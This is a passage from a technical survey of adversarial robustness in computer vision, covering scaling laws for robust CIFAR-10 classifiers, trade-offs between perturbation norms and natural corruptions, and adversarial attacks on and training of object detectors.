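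A diffusion model's internal representations of images can also serve as a training signal. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adding this signal improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests ranged from no synthetic images to 50 million.

### How robustness grows with scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger networks and more images could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They did more than 230 training runs, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, with very few repeats within a run. The computation for each run depended on both the size of the network and the number of images.

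They also varied image quality by using three kinds of generator and different numbers of noise-removal steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The FID of their seven image sets ranged from 35.54 for the worst to 1.65 for the best.

All the networks trained with TRADES at a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and fitted several formulas to the results. With their constants filled in, one of them reads

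L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the last term remains, and it is larger when the training images are poorer. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two sets of images that the researchers had not used to fit it.

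To convert the loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. The table applies both formulas to four cases:

| Parameters N | Training images D | FID | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 1.65 | 0.66 | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
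| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The second case needs a hundred times as much computation as the first and gains only five points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, approaching the 90% plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

The height of the plateau is uncertain. Another of their formulas gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the plateau at 87%. The estimate also assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the accuracies of the networks they trained. The law describes one architecture, one dataset and one training method, so a better training method could change it.

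Training uses computation most efficiently when the network and the training set grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had too many parameters for its data. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with 267 million parameters, while a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same computation. Halving the network from its most efficient size required only about 10% more computation to reach the same predicted loss.

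That advice is less reliable for small devices. When fitting the law, Bartoldson and colleagues left out most runs that trained a network with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images. The smallest networks did worse in those runs than the law predicts because they lacked the capacity to benefit from so much data. Including these runs changed the constants only slightly, but the law probably overestimates how well a very small network in a sensor would perform.

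*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of much larger models, also found steady but diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in parameters reduced the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. The study used random changes, masks and corrupted images rather than ℓ∞ attacks computed against each network, so its results are not evidence for or against the 90% plateau.

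### Attacked images that people misclassify

A plateau below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer show the labelled object. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

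If we assume that people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers computed the attacks against the network, not against people, and used only three raters, who knew the project. Some of the raters' mistakes would also have occurred without an attack, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

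Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class. For example, one picture of a horse had come to look like a dog. The remaining 61% showed no clear object.

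These images show a gap in the argument from distances between classes. Stored CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are at least 54 brightness steps apart, but a change of 8 steps can make a horse look like a dog, because the altered picture can look like a dog without being close to any stored photograph of one.

Invalid images can also arise in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that, after the ten-step training attack, looked like either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training still pushes the network to label such pictures "horse". The researchers suggest removing invalid images from both training and tests, but report only preliminary results on how these images affect training.

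Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The raters could still recognise the other 1,902 images that the network misclassified, which make up 72% of its errors.

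## Changes the training did not include, from other attacks to fog and noise

The robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network is measured only against changes of at most 8 brightness steps to each pixel value. An attacker might instead alter a few pixels completely or rotate the picture slightly. Fog, noise and a change of season also alter images without any attacker. Adversarial training helps against some of these changes and makes others more harmful.

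### Three budgets that barely overlap

A budget marks out a region around the original image, and the norm determines its shape. For an image with only two values, the ℓ∞ region is a square, the ℓ₂ region is a disc and the ℓ₁ region is a square standing on one corner. With thousands of values, the corners of these regions point in very different directions. *S2O* (2026), which trains CIFAR-10 networks against all three norms, uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ₂ and 12 for ℓ₁. Each change in the table fits only one of these budgets:

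| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ₂ size | ℓ₁ size | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8 steps | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96 | ℓ∞ only |
| 200 values by a tenth of the range | 0.10 | 1.41 | 20 | ℓ₂ only |
| Four pixels from black to white | 1.00 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ₁ only |

Training against attacks in one norm can weaken a model against attacks in another. An ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear model's margin by ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ₁ attack is strongest when it puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by ε · max|wᵢ|. ℓ∞ training therefore favours a few large weights, while ℓ₁ training favours many small ones.

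Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict can be unavoidable. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature x₁ and many weak ones. With the same numbers as before, the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but can hardly change x₁. An ℓ₁ attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₁ from +1 to −1, but would need a budget of about 300 to cancel the sum of the weak features.

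| Classifier | Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under the ℓ₁ attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only x₁ | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Uses only the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Always answers "+1" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No classifier can have an average accuracy above 50% across the two attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can take an input labelled +1 and shift its weak features to where they would be for −1. The ℓ₁ attacker can take an input labelled −1 and reverse x₁. The two attacks produce inputs from exactly the same distribution, so any answer right for one attack is wrong for the other.

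Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the reliable feature to an unexpected position. They caution that real images are far more complicated than this task, so they also measured the conflict on real datasets.

### Training on several attacks at once

For each training image, their software computed one adversarial example per type of attack. "Average" training uses the mean loss over these examples, while "max" training uses only the highest loss, which matches an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image. Either way, the computation needed to generate the examples grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

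The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker can choose between two types of attack. The budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 7.84 for ℓ₁. The spatial attack rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to three pixels.

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ₁ attack | ℓ∞ or spatial attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average | 59.4% | 65.2% |
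| Both, max | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if there were no conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ changes had 71.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed its weakness. Training on both types of change recovered most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy remained about five percentage points below that of separate specialist networks. An attacker can also blend attacks, for example using part of the permitted rotation and part of the ℓ∞ budget on the same image. Blending lowered the best network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

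On MNIST, training on ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. The network's first layer learned to ignore pixel values below the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. This protects blank pixels against ℓ∞ changes, but it also makes their gradient zero. An ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ attacker may raise a single pixel far above 0.3, but gradient-based attacks miss this option because the gradient is zero, so only attacks that don't use gradients revealed the weakness. PGD training can therefore mask gradients even when each attack takes many steps.

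Instead of listing norms, a developer can limit how different the altered image looks. The LPIPS distance measures this difference by passing the original and altered images through a neural network and comparing the network's internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this distance to limit the changes made during training. The aim is to cover every change that people would not notice, including kinds of attack that the developer has not thought of.

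Kang, Sun and colleagues (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019) tested ImageNet defences on a varied set of attacks, four of them new, and found little robustness to attacks not used in training.

### What MultiRobustBench measures

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three types limit the size of the change by its ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ norm. The others shift colours, move pixels slightly, stretch the image elastically, alter its JPEG encoding under either of two norms, or stay within an LPIPS limit. None of the networks had trained on all nine types.

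Robust accuracies under such different attacks are hard to average, because some attacks are harder for every network. Dai and colleagues therefore divided each accuracy by that of an 18-layer ResNet trained specifically against the attack in question:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the tested network / accuracy of the specialist

If the specialist classifies 60% of the attacked images correctly and the tested network 30%, the ratio is 50%. The benchmark ranks networks by their average ratio over all 180 attacks and, separately, by their lowest ratio.

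The best average was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ changes with additional data. A network trained only on ℓ₂ changes, but with a million synthetic images, averaged 65.44. A network trained on LPIPS changes had the highest minimum ratio, but this was only 3.30, and the network's clean accuracy was only 72.47%. Every network therefore fell below the 10% accuracy of guessing under at least one attack. An attacker who can try all 180 attacks would almost always succeed, although most individual attacks do much less damage.

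Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. No network's ratio, averaged over the 20 strengths, was above 38.48 for elastic stretching or 50.35 for small pixel shifts. More synthetic training images raised the average ratio but barely changed the lowest.

In these tests, ResNets with 18 or 34 layers generally did better than those with 50 or 101, perhaps because the larger networks overfitted to the training attacks. This is the opposite of the usual result for ℓ∞ robustness, and it is useful where a device can run only a small network.

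The 2023 rankings don't include later defences, but *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes limited gains from training on several attacks, redesigning the loss, enlarging the network and combining networks.

### Noise, blur and fog

For changes that nobody intends, researchers often use CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks with different training on it. One trained with random noise added to the images. Another used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, from which they had removed brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

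| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Random noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
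| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training helped against noise, some kinds of blur and compression, but it lowered accuracy under fog by 17 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Compared with their own accuracy on those images, the adversarially trained network lost 14.6 points under fog and the ordinary one lost 6.3. Under low contrast, the adversarially trained network lost 10.3 points and the ordinary one lost 14.0, so lower accuracy on unaltered images explains the adversarially trained network's whole deficit there. Adversarial training can do more harm at high severity. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.66% to 55.29%.

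Averages over all corruptions can hide such losses. The adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy than the ordinary one but a worse mean corruption error (108 against 100), which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error. This measure gives a lot of weight to fog, where the adversarially trained network's error rate is almost three times as high as the ordinary network's.

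Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the brightening from ground to sky, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so random noise, which contains all frequencies equally, stands out most in the high ones. Fog and contrast loss mainly alter the low ones. On this account, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which makes it more vulnerable when the low ones change.

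Several experiments support this. The researchers added waves of fixed ℓ₂ size, one at a time, to CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. When noise was confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. In another test, the researchers put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. The network's accuracy improved under noise and blur and fell under fog and low contrast, much as it does with adversarial training.

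Frequency is not the whole explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise that matched fog's mix of frequencies, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in an image. The Fourier account is therefore more useful for predicting the benefits of adversarial training than for repairing the harm.

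Filtering out high frequencies also might not stop an attacker. Changes made to attack the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but the network was vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker could use low-frequency changes instead. PGD's changes were already concentrated at low frequencies when it attacked the adversarially trained network.

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether adversarial training helps with image corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that standard ℓ∞ training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, especially under fog and low contrast, and noted that earlier studies on smaller images had reported improvements. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) attributes much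 of the outcome to the size of the perturbation budget. With a well-chosen budget, adversarial training improved both accuracy and the reliability of confidence estimates on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. The budget that works best against attacks may not be the best one for bad weather.

### New sites and seasons

Corruption tests apply computed effects to existing pictures, whereas at a new site the background, light and objects differ. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to computed corruptions only weakly predicts robustness to such natural changes. Of the methods tested on ImageNet networks, only training on more diverse data helped with several kinds of natural change.

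Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, closely resemble the camera beside the track. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for natural changes, an ordinary network had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on camera-trap images like those in its training set, but 31.0 on images from unfamiliar conditions. Macro F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications and weights every species equally.

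Adversarial training made this problem worse in *DAFT* (2022), which tested ResNets of five sizes on the same camera-trap data. The table gives their accuracy under unfamiliar conditions:

| Training | 18 layers | 50 layers | 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial | 41.2% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| TRADES | 42.7% | 47.9% | 53.0% |
| DAFT | 54.3% | 57.2% | 58.7% |

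DAFT, the study's own method, distills adversarially fine-tuned networks. Its success shows that adversarial examples can help prepare for a new site, even though training directly on them reduced accuracy at all five sizes.

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) trained networks with ten-step PGD on camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. The training usually increased robustness to attacks, but it had no consistent effect on accuracy under natural changes, and some camera-trap networks did worse. Across more than 500 networks, the two properties were largely independent. Corso and colleagues chose the training settings at random, so better settings might have produced a benefit.

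The effect may be weak partly because PGD perturbations don't resemble the changes that occur at a real site. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes how vegetation, light, weather and the mix of species change in front of a single camera. On average, the two most common classes account for about 71% of a camera's images. A network trained mostly on those classes may do badly when others become common, and training on small changes to pixel values doesn't prepare it for that.

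Few newer studies test adversarially trained networks on outdoor images under natural change, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to use camera-trap images. Suitable data exist. *WildIng* (2026) trains on camera-trap images from one region and tests on images from another. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, along with ordinary object detectors for comparison.

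The closest recent evidence comes from sound recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on spectrograms, images of sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The training recordings usually featured one bird at close range, while the test recordings came from unattended field recorders and included background noise and overlapping calls.

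Adversarial training raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest relative gain, from 0.25 to 0.31, was on a particularly noisy set, and the score on one set fell by 0.01. The network was still easy to attack. It had trained with a budget of 0.1, but a ten-step PGD attack with half that budget left less than 1% of its performance. A gain at new sites is therefore not evidence of robustness to attacks, or vice versa.

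A developer who knows which conditions to expect can train for them directly. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the ℓ∞ budget with a generative network trained to reproduce how a natural condition alters images. The classifier is trained on whichever of the generator's versions of each image it handles worst. On tasks with difficult natural conditions, this improved accuracy by up to 20 to 30 percentage points over classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks. The generator worked on other datasets without retraining, so a manufacturer could collect images of a condition once and use them to prepare sensors for several sites.

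## Adversarial training for object detectors

Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers, which can only mislabel an image. A detector can miss an object, misplace a bounding box or report an object that isn't there, and a defense has to prevent all of these errors because an attacker can exploit any of them. Adversarial training makes detectors more robust, as it does classifiers, but it greatly reduces their performance on unaltered images.

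### The three parts of the loss

During training, software matches some of a detector's candidate boxes to the objects that people have marked. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, divide the loss of a modern detector into three parts:

- The class loss is the cross-entropy over the matched boxes.
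- The position loss compares the centre, width and height of each matched box with the correct values. An error z in one of these numbers typically adds 0.5z² if z is smaller than 1, and |z| − 0.5 if it is larger.
- The objectness loss measures how well the detector judges whether a box contains any object at all. It covers every candidate box, including those on empty road.

Some detectors have no separate objectness score. SSD, a fast detector used in many defence studies, treats "background" as one more class, so its loss has only two parts.

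After scoring, the detector applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. This step uses both confidence and position, so an attack on either can change which boxes it keeps.

### Missed, invented and mislabelled objects

An attacker hides a truck by lowering the objectness of its boxes, and makes the detector report a truck that isn't there by raising the objectness of a box on empty road. The attacker makes the detector classify a truck as a car by changing only the class probabilities.

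Other attacks target non-maximum suppression. Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes so that they no longer overlap, which fills the output with false detections. PhantomSponges adds so many false objects that it also slows the detector down. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed boxes so that they replace better ones.

Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels is offset horizontally by 3 pixels from a true box of the same size, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, and the detection counts. An offset of 4 pixels lowers the IoU to 60/140, or 0.43, which is below the minimum.

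Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over classes. An mAP of 70% doesn't mean the detector finds 70% of the objects.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attacked an ordinary SSD detector on PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes. Changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps reduced the detector's mAP from 72% to about 4%. In one example, the attack made the detector mislabel a dining table, miss a horse and a person, and report a chair that wasn't there.

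### Conflicting gradients

A detector's classification and localization losses depend on most of the same network, so they also share its weaknesses. Zhang and Wang found that attacks on the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and that attacks on the localization loss also caused wrong labels. But the gradients of the two losses were only partly aligned and differed in size.

Suppose an image has four pixels. The slopes of the class loss are (3, 3, 4, 1) and those of the position loss are (3, 3, −1, −3). Both losses rise if the attacker brightens the first two pixels, but they disagree about the other two. The table shows the effect of one FGSM step, in multiples of ε:

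| Loss attacked | Direction of the step | Rise in class loss | Rise in position loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | +, +, +, + | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Position only | +, +, −, − | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Sum of both | +, +, +, − | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Attacking the sum of the class and position losses raises the total most, but it attacks neither loss at full strength. Zhang and Wang's multi-task training instead starts from a random point within the budget and takes one FGSM step that raises the class loss and, separately, one that raises the position loss. It then trains on whichever of the two images has the higher total loss, which in this example is the one from the class attack.

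They compared this method with simpler forms of adversarial training, using SSD on PASCAL VOC and a budget of 8 steps. DAG is a published attack that uses only the class loss. All figures are mAP.

| Examples used in training | Clean images | Class attack | Position attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Class attack | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
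| Position attack | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 17.2% |
| Attack on the sum | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Multi-task | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Training against attacks on the summed task losses, the direct equivalent of Mądry's method, gave the worst clean mAP and the least robustness to the class attack among the adversarially trained detectors. Zhang and Wang attribute this to conflicting gradients. A plausible reason for their own method's lead is that the detector trains on images that attack one task at full strength. Higher total losses can't be the reason, because an ideal attack on the sum could choose any image that the separate attacks can reach.

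*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) gives some support to this account. Its training method worked no better with attacks on the total loss than with attacks on the class loss alone, so the method also computes two adversarial examples and keeps one.

Multi-task training uses only single-step attacks, which can cause catastrophic overfitting in classifiers. Zhang and Wang did not see this in their single-task detectors, whose mAP stayed fairly stable as they increased the number of PGD steps. However, robustness is still low. Even the multi-task detector loses 24 points of clean mAP, and the class attack lowers mAP by another 19. Small objects and objects that look alike remained difficult, which matters for a camera that sees most vehicles from a distance.

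### Balancing objects and classes

An image often contains several objects, and a single perturbation has to attack them all. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) notes that attacks on the total loss often leave some objects correctly detected. One object's loss can grow without limit, so an attack may increase the total more by making one error worse than by causing another. A common class can also dominate the loss because it has more boxes.

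Their remedy for the unlimited growth is to cap the class loss and the position loss of each object at 6. For the imbalance between classes, they first average the capped losses within each class and then average over the classes:

L = (1/C) · Σ over classes c of [ (1/n_c) · Σ over boxes of class c of (class loss + position loss) ]

Here C is the number of classes in the image and n_c is the number of matched boxes in class c. If nine boxes lie on parked cars and one lies on a truck, the truck gets half the weight in the class-wise average, compared with a tenth in an ordinary average. An attack computed during training is therefore much more likely to target the truck too.

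The researchers tested SSD on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, which has 80 classes and more objects per image. Object-wise training uses the caps without balancing the classes. All figures in the table are mAP, and the attack is ten-step PGD on the class-wise loss with a budget of 8 steps.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 0.6% | 45.1% | 0.3% |
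| Multi-task, fast version | 46.6% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 7.7% |
| Object-wise | 51.8% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| Class-wise | 51.3% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 9.2% |

Balancing the classes helped on COCO but not on VOC, where most images contain few classes. Under this attack, class-wise training gained less than two points over multi-task training on either dataset.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. After class-wise training, average precision on VOC under the same attack was 43.5% for cars and 31.6% for people, but 8.7% for cats and 3.3% for cows. An operator counting one kind of object therefore needs the figure for that class.

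### RobustDet

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) found that when a detector is adversarially trained, learning from clean images conflicts with learning from attacked ones, more so for classifying objects than for locating them. Under attack, the detector's boxes stayed roughly in place, but its labels were much less reliable. The paper introduced RobustDet, which uses different filters for clean and attacked images.

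RobustDet adds three components to a detector such as SSD: a discriminator that estimates whether the image is clean or attacked, convolutional layers that generate their filters from that estimate, and a component that reconstructs a clean version of the image. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet has a higher mAP than multi-task and class-wise training on both clean and attacked images. Even at best, its mAP is 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

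Winter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Hu, which suggests that the discriminator works mainly against strong changes and less well against weak ones. Li, Chen and Hu also found that starting from a backbone (the part of the detector that extracts features) already trained on adversarial examples improves robustness. This method is simpler and requires no change to the detector's architecture.

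### A common benchmark for attacks

Studies of detectors use different datasets, budgets and definitions of success, which makes their results hard to compare. Winter and colleagues therefore tested four published attacks on seven detectors. All seven had been trained on COCO, and the test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007.

- OSFD distorts the features that the network computes from objects, which causes errors of every kind.
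- EBAD aims for wrong labels. It combines several known detectors and refines the image using the loss of a chosen victim.
- CAA also aims for wrong labels, but takes into account which objects usually appear together.
- PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to create false detections.

The benchmark has no attack designed only to hide objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one of the required type with public code. This gap is important for security cameras, because an intruder wants to pass them unrecorded. The benchmark also leaves out adversarial patches.

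Besides mAP, the evaluation used one score for position and one for class. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so wrong labels don't affect it. The classification success ratio is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly, a form of recall. On the YOLOv3 detector, EBAD with ε = 30 reduced AP_loc only from 79.6% to 64.1%, but halved the success ratio from 85.8% to 42.0%. OSFD reduced them to 5.2% and 25.6%. AP_loc can be so much lower than the success ratio because false detections reduce only AP_loc.

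The attacks' ε values are not comparable. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to each pixel value, while in CAA it limits the change at each step of the attack, so with ε = 30 the largest change in an image averaged 56 brightness levels. OSFD changed pixel values by at most 7 levels, yet its images looked more altered, as measured by LPIPS distance, than those of EBAD with ε = 10. EBAD with ε = 50 distorts images severely.

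### Transfer between detectors

The next table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. Winter and colleagues computed CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, so the CAA column shows white-box results for these two detectors. For OSFD, the table lists the detector used to compute the attack.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30, aimed at YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
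|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8% | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| FCOS | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| YOLOX | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DETR | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| DINO | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

OSFD is the most effective attack overall because it transfers well. CAA and EBAD do far less damage to detectors that were not used to compute them. PhantomSponges, which isn't in the table, reduced no detector's mAP by more than a fifth.

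DINO, a transformer-based detector, resisted every transferred attack better than the other detectors. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, but two other detectors that use transformers, DETR and a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, each lost more than 85% of their mAP to OSFD attacks crafted on YOLOv3.

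OSFD damaged DINO most when the researchers computed the attack on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same family as DINO's. An attacker with a substitute model closer to DINO might do more damage. The researchers did not attack DINO directly in this benchmark, so DINO's scores do not measure its white-box robustness.

Small differences in software can also weaken an attack. TOG, an older attack, reduced the mAP of one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.7% to 1.9%, but the same attack images reduced the mAP of another implementation only from 75.8% to 59.5%. Under AFOG, a recent attack on transformers, DETR's mAP was 13.2% at the image size used for the attack, but 66.6% after software returned the images to their original size. Winter and colleagues excluded both attacks for this reason. An attacker who knows how a camera resizes its images could account for that step when computing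 the attack.

### Training on one attack or several

Winter and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence by fine-tuning YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked versions of the VOC training photographs. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3. They computed the OSFD attack on YOLOv3 and used it as the target for EBAD.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
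|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1% | 35.4% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1% | 67.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
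| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Training on OSFD images restored most of the mAP lost to OSFD and lowered mAP on clean images by only 2.3 points. It protected less well against the strongest mislabelling attack, EBAD with ε = 50. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under that attack by more than 11 points and left the other scores about the same or better. The same mixture similarly helped Faster R-CNN, raising its mAP under EBAD from 51.5% to 62.1% but reducing it under OSFD from 67.4% to 65.8%.

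Mixing with CAA helped less. Winter and colleagues think the best mixtures combine attacks with different aims, in this case one that disrupts both positions and classes and one that changes labels.

They also recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones helped YOLOv3 little. With only a quarter of the training images attacked using CAA, its clean mAP rose by 2 points, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. The choice is less clear for Faster R-CNN. With only a quarter of its training images attacked using OSFD, it gained 3.3 points on clean images and 4.2 points under EBAD with ε = 50, but lost 9.4 points under OSFD.

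### Attacks that nobody recomputed

Winter and colleagues tested the fine-tuned detectors with the same attacks as before and do not report recomputing the attacks for the new weights. The scores therefore measure robustness to attacks on the original detectors and probably overstate how robust the fine-tuned detectors would be to direct attacks.

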